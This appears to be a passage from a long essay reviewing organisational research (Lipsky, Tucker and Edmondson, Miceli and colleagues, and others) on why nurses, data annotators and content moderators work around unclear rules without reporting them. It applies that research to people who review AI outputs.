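Other reviewers notice the conflict and carry on anyway. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines a workaround as a change to an existing way of working, intended to get past something people think is blocking their own goals or the organisation's. It requires an established process, a goal, a perceived obstacle, and the ability to devise and carry out a way round it. The lisinopril item already provides the first three, so the rater only has to think of a tie-breaker, such as "specific answers win".

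Alter's examples show how a workaround can leave the records looking normal. Call-centre operators in insurance sales had to fill in certain fields before the system would quote a price. The fields were meant to make the data complete, but operators typed in dummy data, so the records only looked complete. In five nursing homes, the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff most often got round the block by entering the same drug several times to reach the full amount, instead of discussing the order with the pharmacist or physician, so the people who could have corrected the order didn't hear about it.

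Alter's definition of a workaround excludes mistakes and inattention, so a silent guess counts as one only if the reviewer noticed that the case was unclear. Reviewers who didn't notice may need worked examples of conflicting rules, while those who did may need a quicker way to flag the case or a reason to think that someone will answer.

The payoff model belongs to agency theory, which is about how an employer can align a worker's interests with its own. Alter says his theory reverses this approach, because people also work around obstacles when their goals fully match their employer's. A rater may guess because she wants the client to have its dataset by Friday. A bonus for flags might still change what she does, but it would be odd to call her selfish. Alter's definition doesn't specify whether she mentions the conflict afterwards, a question that research on employee silence addresses.

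### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that organisations produce silence among their employees. They start with managers, who often dislike negative feedback and may believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers with these beliefs tend to centralise decisions, give employees few channels for feedback, and react badly to the feedback they get. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Once that view is common, newcomers learn it from colleagues without testing it themselves.

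Reviewers who fear that a question will count against them need protection, such as anonymity. Anonymity won't help reviewers whose questions have gone unanswered, because what they need is a reply. It seems likely that the Bard raters' experience with the comments field made them see questions as futile more than it made them afraid to ask.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), place more of the cause in beliefs that employees bring with them. They used interviews and surveys to identify five unspoken rules about speaking up:

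- The boss probably feels attached to the current way of doing things, and will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up can harm your career.

People learn these rules from living and working in hierarchies, so they may follow them even under a manager who would welcome the question. The rule about solutions is particularly awkward for reviewers, who can often say only that two instructions conflict. A flagging form with a compulsory "suggested fix" box would make this worse. The rule against bypassing the boss matters when a team lead has already given an answer that the reviewer thinks is wrong, because taking the question to the client would then mean bypassing the team lead.

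Both theories describe people who have something to say and hold it back, so they explain less about a rater who has stopped noticing the conflict. They also assume a boss and a workplace, which a vendor's annotation centre has and an online task marketplace mostly lacks. Someone who takes tasks from a stranger may have nobody to fear and still see no point in speaking up. Surveys have since measured how often employees cite fear, futility and other reasons for keeping quiet.

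### Street-level algorithms

In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) apply Lipsky's ideas to online platforms. Their main claim is that a police officer or judge who meets a new kind of case can reconsider what a rule is for before deciding, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training and can adjust only later, after feedback or retraining. They illustrate this with a YouTube algorithm that classed videos by transgender people as sexually explicit under the platform's advertising rules.

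Alkhatib and Bernstein use Facebook's moderators as an example of people who think before they decide. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, the company changed its nudity policy, and the moderation team had to work out what counted as breastfeeding, including whether it counted if the baby wasn't eating or the child was older. They say that the team debated the options and the reasons behind them, whereas a trained classifier would have applied what it had learned.

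Software scores crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, against gold items or against one another. It can't distinguish an unusual but defensible answer from a wrong one, so workers can lose their pay and damage their reputation for defensible work. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare the software to a factory foreman and point out that a human foreman could at least have looked at why the work was unusual.

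The paper therefore claims that people can refine a rule as they apply it. It does not claim that reviewers report their refinements, and it explicitly leaves out the ways frontline staff depart from what their managers want. A rater might think hard about the lisinopril item, decide that safety should come first, and tick "unsafe". She has done what Alkhatib and Bernstein admire, but the guideline writer still learns nothing. The team in the Facebook example could discuss the policy. A rater with a three-minute deadline has much less opportunity to do so, and one whose pay depends on gold items has a reason to behave like the classifier.

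The contrast with machines is also less accurate now, as Alkhatib and Bernstein expected it might be, because current language models can reason about a written policy before they apply it. But a model that resolves a conflict in its own reasoning and returns only a label, like a rater who does the same, leaves the guidelines unchanged.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Lipsky says his analysis depends on particular working conditions, and that a legal-aid office that gave each lawyer only four or five cases would behave differently. Reviewers of AI outputs work under some of the conditions he describes.

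| In Lipsky's public services | In reviewing AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Too little time for each case | Similar, where targets are tight |
| Vague or conflicting goals | Similar |
| Quality of work hard to measure | True of unclear cases, though speed and agreement are easy to measure |
| Demand grows with the service | Weaker, because the client pays for the work |
| Direct contact with the people affected | Usually none |
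| Strong protection against dismissal | Often little |
| Some professional standing | Uncommon, except among specialists such as doctors and lawyers |

Job security helped the staff Lipsky studied resist their managers. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to reduce segregation by telling its staff to offer applicants places only in the three housing projects with the most vacancies. Employees who disliked the rule told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and managers at the projects failed to report vacancies. Civil-service rules made these employees hard to dismiss. A contractor whose client can end their access with little notice is less likely to resist a policy this way and has more reason to keep quiet about its faults.

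The frontline workers Lipsky described also valued their discretion and tried to keep it. A police officer may like a vague rule because it leaves room for judgment. For a rater whose errors go on her record, a vague rule is mostly a risk, and she would probably welcome a clear answer. If she stays silent, she is unlikely to be doing it to protect her independence.

Without contact, reviewers can't cope in the most generous way, which is to help the person at the desk. They also lose a source of complaints. A family wrongly refused benefits may come back and argue, but the woman asking about lisinopril doesn't know that a rater exists. Zacka leaves out data transcribers at the US tax authority because they have no direct contact with the public, and for-profit agencies because their staff and managers often have different motives. Both exclusions would cover many reviewers. Similarly, *The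 Impact of Workload on Service Time* (2026) reports that most studies of how frontline staff cope with workload concern services with a lot of discretion and neglect standardised ones.

The prediction about routines applies best to reviewers, because it requires only unclear instructions, time pressure and a repeated decision. Reviewers should develop private or team-wide answers to recurring unclear cases, which then work as unwritten guidelines. Lipsky's observation about measurement also applies. He cites an employment agency whose counsellors turned to the easiest jobseekers once managers began counting placements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that reviewers will likewise favour what is measured. Zacka's account of narrowing judgment is plausible but less certain to apply, since he attributes much of the strain to meeting people whom staff can't help. Moderators who view abuse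 all day face a different kind of strain, and benchmark checkers may face very little. The predictions that staff will openly resist or bend rules to help people don't fit reviewers well.

### The case for letting reviewers decide

Lipsky and Zacka both deny that discretion is a defect. Police officers can't carry instructions for every confrontation, and teachers can't follow a script that suits every child. Zacka adds that an answer written in advance can prejudge a case nobody has seen. As guidelines become more detailed, reviewers also spend more time finding the right paragraph, and two paragraphs are more likely to conflict.

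Reviewers also cannot send every unclear case to someone higher up. Even if they flag only one item in 20, a team lead can get more questions than she has time to answer. Lipsky notes that police officers who want to embarrass their superiors can do so by enforcing the traffic rules to the letter. A reviewer who escalated every doubt would have much the same effect.

Discretion can also correct a bad rule. When New York introduced mandatory life sentences for selling certain drugs, the law also covered recovering addicts who occasionally sold a dose of methadone. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging such people with lesser offences, and newspaper editorials praised him for it. Similarly, a rater who ignores a badly worded rule may be giving the client the label it wanted.

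This defence is strongest when a decision can't wait. A police officer breaking up a fight has to act immediately, and a moderator looking at a threat may have to act almost as quickly. A training label can usually wait until the next day. The defence also depends on what the client wants to collect. If it wants reviewers' own opinions, an official ruling would spoil the data. But if it wants one policy applied consistently, 100 reviewers can each resolve unclear cases sensibly and still produce inconsistent labels.

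Even where reviewers should decide for themselves, they can say how they decided. Lipsky writes that police officers used to overlook residents who illegally opened fire hydrants to cool off on hot days. Some departments later handed out spray caps for the hydrants, which turned the officers' tolerance into official policy. The open hydrants were visible to anyone on the street, whereas a guideline writer can't tell from a column of "helpful" labels what rule the raters made up.

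## Fieldwork among hospital nurses

Nurses depend on doctors for orders and on other departments for supplies, and both can arrive late, incomplete or wrong. A nurse can just work around the problem, or can also tell someone who could prevent it from happening again. Researchers have followed nurses through their shifts and counted how often they did each. These counts provide direct evidence on whether frontline workers report the problems they encounter.

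### What 26 nurses did

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, report on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals because they were known for excellent nursing. The ninth, a small community hospital near the researchers' offices, accounted for about a third of the observation hours.

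They counted 194 failures, or about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning that someone did a task wrongly or needlessly when information the hospital already had could have prevented it. In one case, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist had reviewed her notes and found that she shouldn't have one. The other 166 were problems, in which a nurse lacked something she needed or something got in her way. Medications didn't arrive, doctors hadn't written the necessary orders, and diabetic patients got ordinary food trays.

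One night a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, because it gets the bed made but leaves the cause of the shortage in place. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also does something about the cause. In one case, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse transferred a sleeping two-year-old to a cancer ward and left him there on his specialised bed, which her unit needed back. The ward's nurse returned the bed and also phoned the intensive-care manager so that the other nurse would learn the rule. She began, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble", which suggests that such calls were unusual.

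The nurses mostly followed two unspoken rules. The first was to do what the current patient's care required and nothing more. They did this for 93 percent of problems, without telling anyone afterwards or looking into the cause. Only 7 percent of responses counted as second-order, even though Tucker and Edmondson included anything that drew attention to the problem.

The other rule was that when nurses needed help, they should ask someone they were close to, even if someone else was better placed to fix the problem. They did this for 42 percent of problems, broke the rule for 7 percent, and presumably managed the remaining half without asking. They contacted a doctor immediately about only two problems. Asking a friend protected a nurse's reputation for coping and spared her a conversation with an irritable doctor or manager. The annotators who tilted their monitors towards each other to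 decide how to label a blurry bottle were doing much the same.

Even asking the right person about an unclear case may not fix what made it unclear. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), a profile of Tucker, nurses who received unclear medication instructions for a new patient would track down the doctor to confirm them. This solved the problem for that patient, but the next set of instructions could be just as unclear.

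Researchers still cite the 7 percent figure, for example in *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses*. It represents about a dozen incidents, so it is a rough estimate even for these nurses and provides little evidence about the rate in any other job. Its strength is that it measures what nurses did, whereas the survey in *Correlation Between Self‐Efficacy and Problem‐Solving Behavioral Intentions Regarding Near Misses* asked nursing interns how willing they would be to report a near miss and investigate its cause. An intern could sincerely answer "very willing" and still take linen from the next ward instead of reporting a shortage.

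### Why good nurses left the causes alone

Observation is weaker evidence about why people behave as they do, but Tucker and Edmondson rule out two explanations: that the problems were especially complicated, and that the nurses were lazy. Nine out of ten nurses observed for a whole shift stayed an average of 45 minutes late, without pay, to finish their work.

The paper instead blames three things that hospitals value. Hospitals encourage individual vigilance, so each nurse takes responsibility for solving her own problems and has little reason to think about the system that caused them. They also run units efficiently, which leaves nurses no spare time to follow up on problems. And they empower nurses to work without direct supervision, which takes managers off the floor, although a manager is often the only person with enough authority to resolve problems with another department.

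Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with these failures. Reporting them also took time. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette that making a two-minute call about a problem was a deliberate trade-off that a nurse would feel at the end of her shift, and that documenting a problem could take seven minutes. The 11 nurses in Tucker and Spear's *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (2006) spent an average of 3.1 minutes on each task, so a seven-minute report took the time of about two tasks.

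If that report permanently saved the nurse a fifth of her 33 minutes, she would recover the time she spent on it in little more than one shift. But she had little reason to expect that saving. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." About 70 percent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own.

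Tucker and Edmondson combine these observations in a feedback model. A quick fix removes the obstacle and everything seems to be in balance, but the cause remains, so the problem returns. Quick fixes also make second-order problem solving less likely, because they use up time and, after a delay, contribute to burnout. They are also satisfying, and seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle. The payoff model of reviewing leaves this out, but a reviewer may well enjoy working out a hard item and feel that she has finished with it.

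Most of the model's links are plausible guesses, since the fieldwork wasn't designed to test them. The proposed remedies follow from the model, so they are largely untested too. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the unit, help nurses trace causes, admit their own mistakes so that others feel safe doing so, and act on what they hear. They observed that managers were more likely to learn of problems when they were on the unit, but they give no figures. They also want hospitals to change their idea of a good employee, arguing that a nurse who quietly makes do is less useful to the organisation than a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells both the manager and the supply department.

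An annotation centre could copy some of this by having team leads walk the floor. But a team lead may have to go through a manager to reach the client, whereas a nurse manager can ring another department and get the linen order changed. Team leads also could not walk the floor to see reviewers who work from home for an online marketplace.

### Workarounds that leave a normal record

Some hospital software makes nurses give a reason when they depart from procedure, much as a form might ask a reviewer why she is flagging an item. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied such systems at five American hospitals. The nurse scans barcodes on the medication and the patient's wristband. If something doesn't match, an alert appears, and she must either change what she is doing or override the alert and explain why. The researchers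 watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medications they recorded and in 4.2 percent of patient checks.

For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides (77 percent), the compulsory explanation was only some version of "it won't scan", which didn't distinguish a torn label from a broken scanner. A flagging menu for reviewers would have the same weakness unless it offered separate options for a missing rule and for two rules that conflict.

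Other workarounds produced no override. Nurses attached spare copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorframes and their own belts, and scanned those. The system then recorded an ordinary patient check, although nobody had looked at the wristband. These scans are the closest hospital equivalent of a reviewer guessing without flagging the case. They don't appear in the override rate, so it can't be used to measure how common workarounds were. Observation probably undercounted workarounds too, since the nurses knew they were being watched.

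Many of the causes were mundane, such as chewed wristbands, dead batteries and carts that didn't fit through the door. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode. Staff often reported the causes, committees discussed them, and the vendors knew about many of them, so more reports would have achieved little unless someone acted on them. Changes to the software and to hospital policies did reduce several of the workarounds. Koppel and colleagues doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would have done the same, and recommend making it easier to follow a procedure than to get round it.

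### When workarounds do harm

For *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,741 nurses about how often people on their units used workarounds, such as borrowing another patient's medication or marking routine tests as urgent, and how often supplies, equipment and other staff were unavailable. They then compared the answers with audits of pressure injuries (bedsores) covering 21,965 patient assessments on 262 units. Nurses can prevent many of these injuries by turning immobile patients every two hours, which takes time and at least two people.

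Units with more workarounds did not have significantly more injuries overall. But where supply and staffing failures were rare, a one-standard-deviation increase in workarounds went with about a 50 percent higher risk of injury. Where failures were common, workarounds had no clear effect either way. The average number of injuries per 100 patients shows the same pattern:

| | Few workarounds | Many workarounds |
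|---|---|---|
| **Few failures** | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| **Many failures** | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Tucker and colleagues suggest that workarounds are mostly shortcuts on well-supplied units, but that on badly supplied units some of them get patients the care they need. This explanation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. A careless team might take more shortcuts and also forget to turn patients, without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted for staffing levels and how responsive the unit's leaders were, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Tucker's 2016 laboratory experiment is better suited to testing causes.

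Tucker and colleagues also warn that a hospital that suppresses workarounds without fixing its supply problems might make care worse. A client that forbade guessing while its dosage rules still conflicted could likewise stall its queue without getting better labels. But when the guidelines do settle a case, a reviewer has no such justification for a private shortcut.

### Missing linen and unclear rules

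A nurse without linen can't make the bed, so she knows she has a problem. A rater can overlook a conflict between two rules and still tick "helpful". In Tucker and Edmondson's terms, an unnoticed conflict is closer to an error than to a problem. They point out that people are unaware of their errors while making them, and conclude that managers have to prevent errors by redesigning the work. Their 7 percent figure mostly describes people who knew something was wrong. The share of unclear cases that reach someone who can fix the guidelines could easily be lower among reviewers, although a quick flag button would raise it.

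Tucker and Spear found weak evidence that faulty instructions are easier to overlook than missing supplies. Their observer recorded 1.2 supply problems and 1.4 problems with medical orders per eight-hour shift. The 520 nurses they surveyed about their most recent shift also reported 1.2 supply problems, but only 0.54 problems with orders. The comparison is rough because the survey covered more hospitals and only about a quarter of those invited replied.

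Even when problems are easy to record, some still go unrecorded. Stevens and Ferrer (2016), in *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, gave nurses at two Texas hospitals a pocket card on which to tally failures as they happened. The nurses recorded an average of 5.6 failures per 12-hour shift, less than half the hourly rate that Tucker and Spear had observed elsewhere. Nurses may have found the card too much trouble, left out failures that reflected badly on their unit, or stopped noticing the common ones. Stevens and Ferrer couldn't tell which, because no observer counted failures alongside the nurses.

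*A qualitative study describing nursing home nurses sensemaking* (Vogelsmeier, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to reviewing AI outputs, because the nurses had to judge written material. Researchers gave 26 nurses four written cases of patients moving from hospital to a nursing home, each with two discrepancies in the medication orders. Half of the nurses were registered nurses and half were licensed practical nurses, who had about a year of technical training. The registered nurses tended to ask whether the orders made sense for the patient, while the practical nurses mostly compared the lists and assumed that any changes were intentional.

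One registered nurse recalled a woman who had been treated in a hospital for low sodium. According to the discharge papers, the hospital had stopped her Celebrex, a painkiller. The nurse knew that Celexa, an antidepressant with a similar name, can cause low sodium, so she called around until she found out that the hospital had meant to stop the Celexa. Someone who only compared the medication lists could have accepted the change without feeling that they were guessing.

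Some practical nurses also regarded questions as a sign of incompetence. One complained that registered nurses "question themselves over everything". With 13 volunteers in each group, the study is too small to show how common this attitude is, and interviews don't show what people do on a busy shift. But Vogelsmeier and colleagues had already seen similar differences when they observed real transfers. Their method would also work for AI review. A client could plant items on which two of its rules conflict and count how many reviewers notice.

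## Fieldwork among annotators, moderators and red-teamers

Fieldwork among reviewers gives almost no idea of how often they guess, because an annotator's click looks the same to an observer whether she knew the answer or guessed. Guessing is harder to observe than a workaround such as a nurse taking linen from another hospital unit. Fieldwork gives better evidence about what managers count, whom reviewers ask when they are openly unsure, and how far those questions are passed on.

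Few researchers have done this fieldwork, partly because they usually need the employer's permission. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues signed a confidentiality agreement with the company behind the two Indian annotation centres, and senior managers helped them pick five projects to follow. One researcher then visited four times, for a week each time, between June and August 2022. Managers who help choose what a visitor sees will probably favour projects that run well, so conditions elsewhere may have been worse.

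### What the Indian centres counted

Almost every project had an hourly tracker, often a shared spreadsheet where annotators entered how many tasks they had finished. Team leads announced the end of each hour. On one project the target was 25 events an hour, and annotators who missed it could not leave for lunch.

Team leads also used the tracker to find people in difficulty. An annotator with doubts would slow down, and her low count would alert the team lead even if she hadn't meant to flag anything. But this identifies only people who stop to think. Those who guess keep up the pace, so their counts look the same as those of people who had no doubts.

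On the checkout project, where annotators corrected shoppers' bills for stores without tills, tasks arrived too unevenly for an hourly target, so managers used average handling time instead. A daily report showed each annotator's time in green if it met the baseline and in red if it didn't. The baseline came from a trial that lasted about an hour, and a senior manager complained that clients ignored how tiring the task becomes when people do it every day. An hour is also unlikely to include many rare cases, so the baseline may leave annotators no time to ask about the ones that are unclear.

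Managers combined these figures into a performance score from 1 to 4, with separate parts for productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". An overturned verdict lowered an annotator's accuracy even if her reading of a vague rule was defensible. The goodwill part asked, among other things, whether she complied with instructions, took on tasks readily, helped her teammates and avoided unplanned leave. She could earn some credit for answering a neighbour's question, but none of the criteria that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues list would have rewarded her for finding a fault in the instructions.

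Managers also risked losing business. One centre grew from five people on a client's first project to more than 1,500 working for the same client ten years later. Another checked every task on the checkout project at its own expense, found 99.5 percent of them correct, and used the figure to propose that the client pay for quality checkers. Managers knew that resisting a client's hourly target could harm their bids for more work. They may have had the same worry about sending the client a long list of doubts, although the study doesn't report that anyone held questions back for this reason.

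### A film or a game?

On another project, annotators compared online listings to decide whether two products were the same. An annotator whom the researchers call Teju couldn't tell whether one product was a film or a video game. The description read like those of games she had seen, but the product could have been a film about a game, or a film popular enough to become one. Her colleagues took turns reading both listings, and nobody was sure. Another annotator, Ram, then told her to skip it, saying, "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us."

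This complicates the idea that targets make reviewers guess. A wrong match could lower Teju's accuracy, but skipping would only set her back one item, or 0.4 percent, on a daily target that a team lead put at 250 products. When reviewers can skip and managers watch errors closely, skipping can easily be the safest choice. If the client removed the skip button, reviewers would probably guess instead.

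Either way, the client would not find out what was wrong with the listing. Several people had just worked out why it was unclear, and the client would have learned more from one line by any of them than from the skip. That line might have led to a rule for films with tie-in games, or to a request for better product descriptions.

The advice came from a fellow annotator, not a manager. This fits Morrison and Milliken's theory that employees learn from one another when to keep quiet. However, it is a single episode, which Chandhiramowuli and colleagues chose to illustrate their argument. They say annotators had reason to skip complex or ambiguous tasks, but they didn't count how often people skipped, guessed or asked. Guessing may have been more common on the checkout project, where a shopper's bill depended on the verdict.

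### Four steps to the client

At an annotation firm in Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question first asked a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't answer, the question went to the team leader, who could ask the quality analysts, who could ask the client. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes this process, based on fieldwork in 2019 at that firm and another in Sofia, Bulgaria. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of other annotation firms and staff at a company that buys annotations.

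A ladder like this keeps trivial questions away from the client, but also some that the client should have seen. If reviewers, team leaders and quality analysts each settled half of the questions they received, only one in eight would reach the client. Those would be the questions nobody at the firm felt able to answer, not necessarily the most common ones. A team leader might answer the same question every day without realising that the instructions need another sentence. Miceli and colleagues found that the firms kept few records of how they reached such decisions, so the client couldn't recover them later.

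The client had the final say, and workers mostly accepted that it knew best. A reviewer called Elisabeth recalled being sure of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected the work. She concluded that she had been wrong all along, and perhaps she had, since the client's instructions were apparently clear. But people at a firm that treats every correction this way will also blame themselves when the instructions are ambiguous.

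On another project, the team had almost no instructions. A large local corporation was testing several vendors and asked each to count and classify the vehicles in footage from a petrol station. Six people worked together to decide questions such as whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said the firm's quality analyst. The firm was competing for a contract and may not have wanted to look as if it needed help.

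On a face-labelling project in Sofia, nobody seemed to notice anything unclear. Annotators had to record the sex, age group and ethnicity of everyone in a set of phone photos. The age groups overlapped, so a two-year-old could be either a baby or a child, and a 65-year-old either an adult or an old person. None of the seven ethnic labels was an obvious choice for people from the Middle East, who made up about 98 percent of the firm's workers. The researcher thought many of the faces would be hard to classify. Ali, the project manager, zoomed in on one to point out wrinkles she could barely see. He said everything was clear and added, "I think this is a project nobody asked me about."

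A flag button would not have helped annotators who saw nothing unclear. But the interviews can't show that everyone was as confident as Ali. The firm paid by the picture or the annotation, many workers spoke limited English, and the founder had suggested whom to interview. Some annotators may have had doubts they didn't want to share with a visitor. An intern at the firm also suspected that clients would prefer "an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions", which would give managers little reason to look for doubts.

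### When there is nobody to ask

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) extended this work to three online platforms where Venezuelans found annotation tasks. They analysed 210 sets of instructions and 55 interviews. Some of the interviews came from the earlier fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The platforms gave workers no way to send feedback to clients. One worker, Gonzalo, had to label hateful posts and found that real posts were rarely as simple as the examples in the instructions. He thought the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. The client would mark his work as wrong if he disagreed, so he had to predict its answer even when he had a firm opinion.

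A mistake could cost these workers much more than the fee for one item. They earned about $20 a week on average, and the platforms paid out only after a worker had accumulated a minimum of $5 to $12. Anyone who lost access before reaching the minimum lost the unpaid earnings too. A worker with diabetes, who had to pay for her own insulin, told the researchers that a platform was her only income. In the payoff model, a larger penalty for errors makes flagging more attractive, but only if workers have somewhere to send the flag. Otherwise, they can only predict the client's answer as carefully as possible or avoid the task.

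They helped one another do both. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, they warned each other about tasks with bugs that marked correct answers as wrong. Some wrote guides in Spanish, because most of those interviewed knew little English and the platforms offered instructions only in English or in a poor automatic translation. The guides translated the labels and definitions, added examples, and explained how to keep accuracy high and avoid a ban. One worker who wrote a guide to a hate-speech task said it came from their own experience of the task.

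A guide like this is a second set of guidelines that the client did not write and has probably never seen. It may prevent many errors, but it may also spread the same misreading to hundreds of people. The client would benefit from reading it, since it lists the points that workers found confusing enough to explain to strangers.

Clients did learn about some problems. One client added videos to a task whose instructions covered only images, then updated the instructions after workers couldn't apply them. The Buenos Aires firm's most important client wrote its instructions with the firm's managers and team leaders, who then answered annotators' questions. The firm also sent every client a monthly report that included problems it had encountered, although its quality analyst said some clients never looked at it. Miceli and Posada still conclude that workers' concerns at the firm "hardly ever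 reach requesters" (the clients). This can be true despite the reports, because managers decide which of the workers' problems to include.

### Answers that stay within the team

Informal help often makes the work better. Annotators at one of the Indian centres were reviewing a checkout system's bill for an adult who had come into a shop with three children. The children raced between the aisles adding items to the cart, and the adult kept putting things back. Three or four annotators split up the video, each following one child, and then agreed on the bill. One annotator alone would have taken much longer or made up an answer.

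A neighbour's answer isn't necessarily a guess, either. The neighbour may have asked the team lead the same question last week, or may know what a Dr Pepper bottle looks like. That gives a reviewer who lacks such knowledge what she needs, at no loss to the client. But neighbours can't fill a gap in the instructions; they can only describe their own usual way of handling such cases.

Those habits can differ between teams. The largest Indian projects had tens of teams of eight to ten people, each with its own lead. If two leads give different answers about colour names in product listings, each team's labels will look consistent, and the conflict will show up only if someone compares the teams. The Sofia firm did look for such conflicts. Ali answered questions in a Slack channel and checked the labels every day, and when annotators' work diverged, he called them into the office to agree on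 an approach. These meetings made the labels more uniform but didn't necessarily establish what the client wanted.

Unlike a tilted monitor, a chat channel keeps a written record of the question. A vendor could search its channels for questions that several people had asked and send those to the client, without asking annotators to do anything new. None of these studies describes a vendor doing this.

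### The people who want a single answer

The people who run annotation projects also meet unclear cases, and they have the authority to settle them. Nine of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had managed annotation as well as done it. Three of them believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but they had to give each a single "gold" label for the next stage of the project. A dataset with one label per item doesn't show that the choice was difficult. If the project then uses such an item to score reviewers, a person who noticed the ambiguity may lose marks for it.

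Most of the managers also tried to reach high agreement, although several doubted that it meant the labels were correct. They thought outsiders would not accept their data without it. One interviewee had worked on labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as repeated references to a woman wanting sex. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, and the annotators couldn't tell whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times. The team had annotators label longer passages so that each exchange counted once. It expected this to raise agreement, but the data no longer recorded how often a jury had heard the claim, and repetition was part of what made the claim persuasive.

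That team knew what it had given up. If an annotator had decided to count each exchange once without telling anyone, the loss would have been the same, but nobody reporting the results would have known to mention it.

Managers could look for guesses by giving the same person the same item again a few weeks later, but hardly any do. One interviewee said, "I don't know that that's ever been done", and Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a test. The test would expose a reviewer who picks at random when unsure, but not one who always follows the same private rule, and fieldwork suggests that such rules are common.

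All ten interviewees were researchers in North America, so commercial clients may behave differently. Their accounts suggest that some managers are aware of ambiguity but remove it because the next stage cannot accommodate it. Other managers may blame the reviewers. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that a failure to explain the task can make the people doing it look lazy.

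### Moderators and their accuracy scores

*Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 current and former staff to report that TikTok moderators in London first had a target of 1,000 videos a day. The target later became 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds per video. Moderators had a minute to look up a policy, which is nearly the time allowed for three videos.

They also had to keep their accuracy above 90 percent. TikTok ranked its moderators against one another too, so even those well above that score were still under pressure. A former moderator called Julius said that a difference of 0.2 percent could decide who got a bonus. Under a ranking like that, every error and every second spent on a question matters.

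When two decisions on a post differed, a quality analyst settled the case. Julius said that such cases had recently also begun to go automatically into the company's performance-improvement process, which he described as a way to get rid of people who scored below 90 percent at least three times in a row. Moderators often disputed the result. A dispute is a kind of escalation, but it happens after the decision and concerns whether the moderator was wrong, so an unclear policy can end up as a mark on her record.

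The policies also kept changing. Another moderator, Boris, complained that they changed every quarter. Teams could meet to discuss new rules and difficult cases, but meetings lowered a moderator's "utilization", the share of paid time spent on the queue.

A trade union for technology workers supported Gebrekidan's report, and the interviews took place before TikTok's mass layoffs in August 2025. The union had an interest in showing bad conditions, although the reported targets are specific enough for TikTok to correct if they are wrong. None of the moderators quoted describes guessing, but the interviews show strong pressure to decide quickly and a new risk in disagreeing, and guessing seems a likely result.

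Moderators' attitudes to their company may matter as well as pressure. In *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, a Stanford University undergraduate thesis that also drew on interviews with TikTok moderators, Gan (2023) argues that they coped with high pressure and little control by identifying with the company, whose culture gave them further reasons to follow its guidelines and decision-making norms. This identification eventually collapsed through burnout or disillusionment. A moderator who is proud of applying the company's rules might be slow to see a gap in them, while one who has lost faith in the company might see the gap and not care. Neither would flag it, but a client would need a different remedy for each.

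Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India and found that they made decisions under several sets of policies and pressure to be efficient. A moderator who has to apply more than one set of policies is more likely to find two that conflict.

### A team where asking was normal

Roberts, Wood and Eadon describe a very different moderation team in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*. The team worked directly for a chat platform they call FanBase, and they interviewed 19 of the team's roughly 40 members in the autumn of 2020. Moderators could ask questions in a team chat room, attend their managers' office hours, or use a channel for second opinions. They needed a colleague's agreement before deleting a very large chat room. A new analyst said that asking was "very normalized".

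In one case, staff noticed more false claims about the 2020 US election in right-wing chat rooms. The team debated whether to punish the users who spread the claims or the rooms that allowed them, and whether its members' own left-wing views were affecting their judgment. After an hour or two without reaching a real conclusion, they warned some of the users. Roberts and colleagues describe the discussion as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation. The moderators had begun to turn an unclear case into a rule, which rarely happens when the people who write the rules work for another company.

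| | FanBase | TikTok in London |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pace | 500 reports a week | 172 videos an hour |
| Average time per case | About 5 minutes in a 40-hour week | About 21 seconds |
| Pay | $90,000 a year on average | £23,000 to £25,000 a year |
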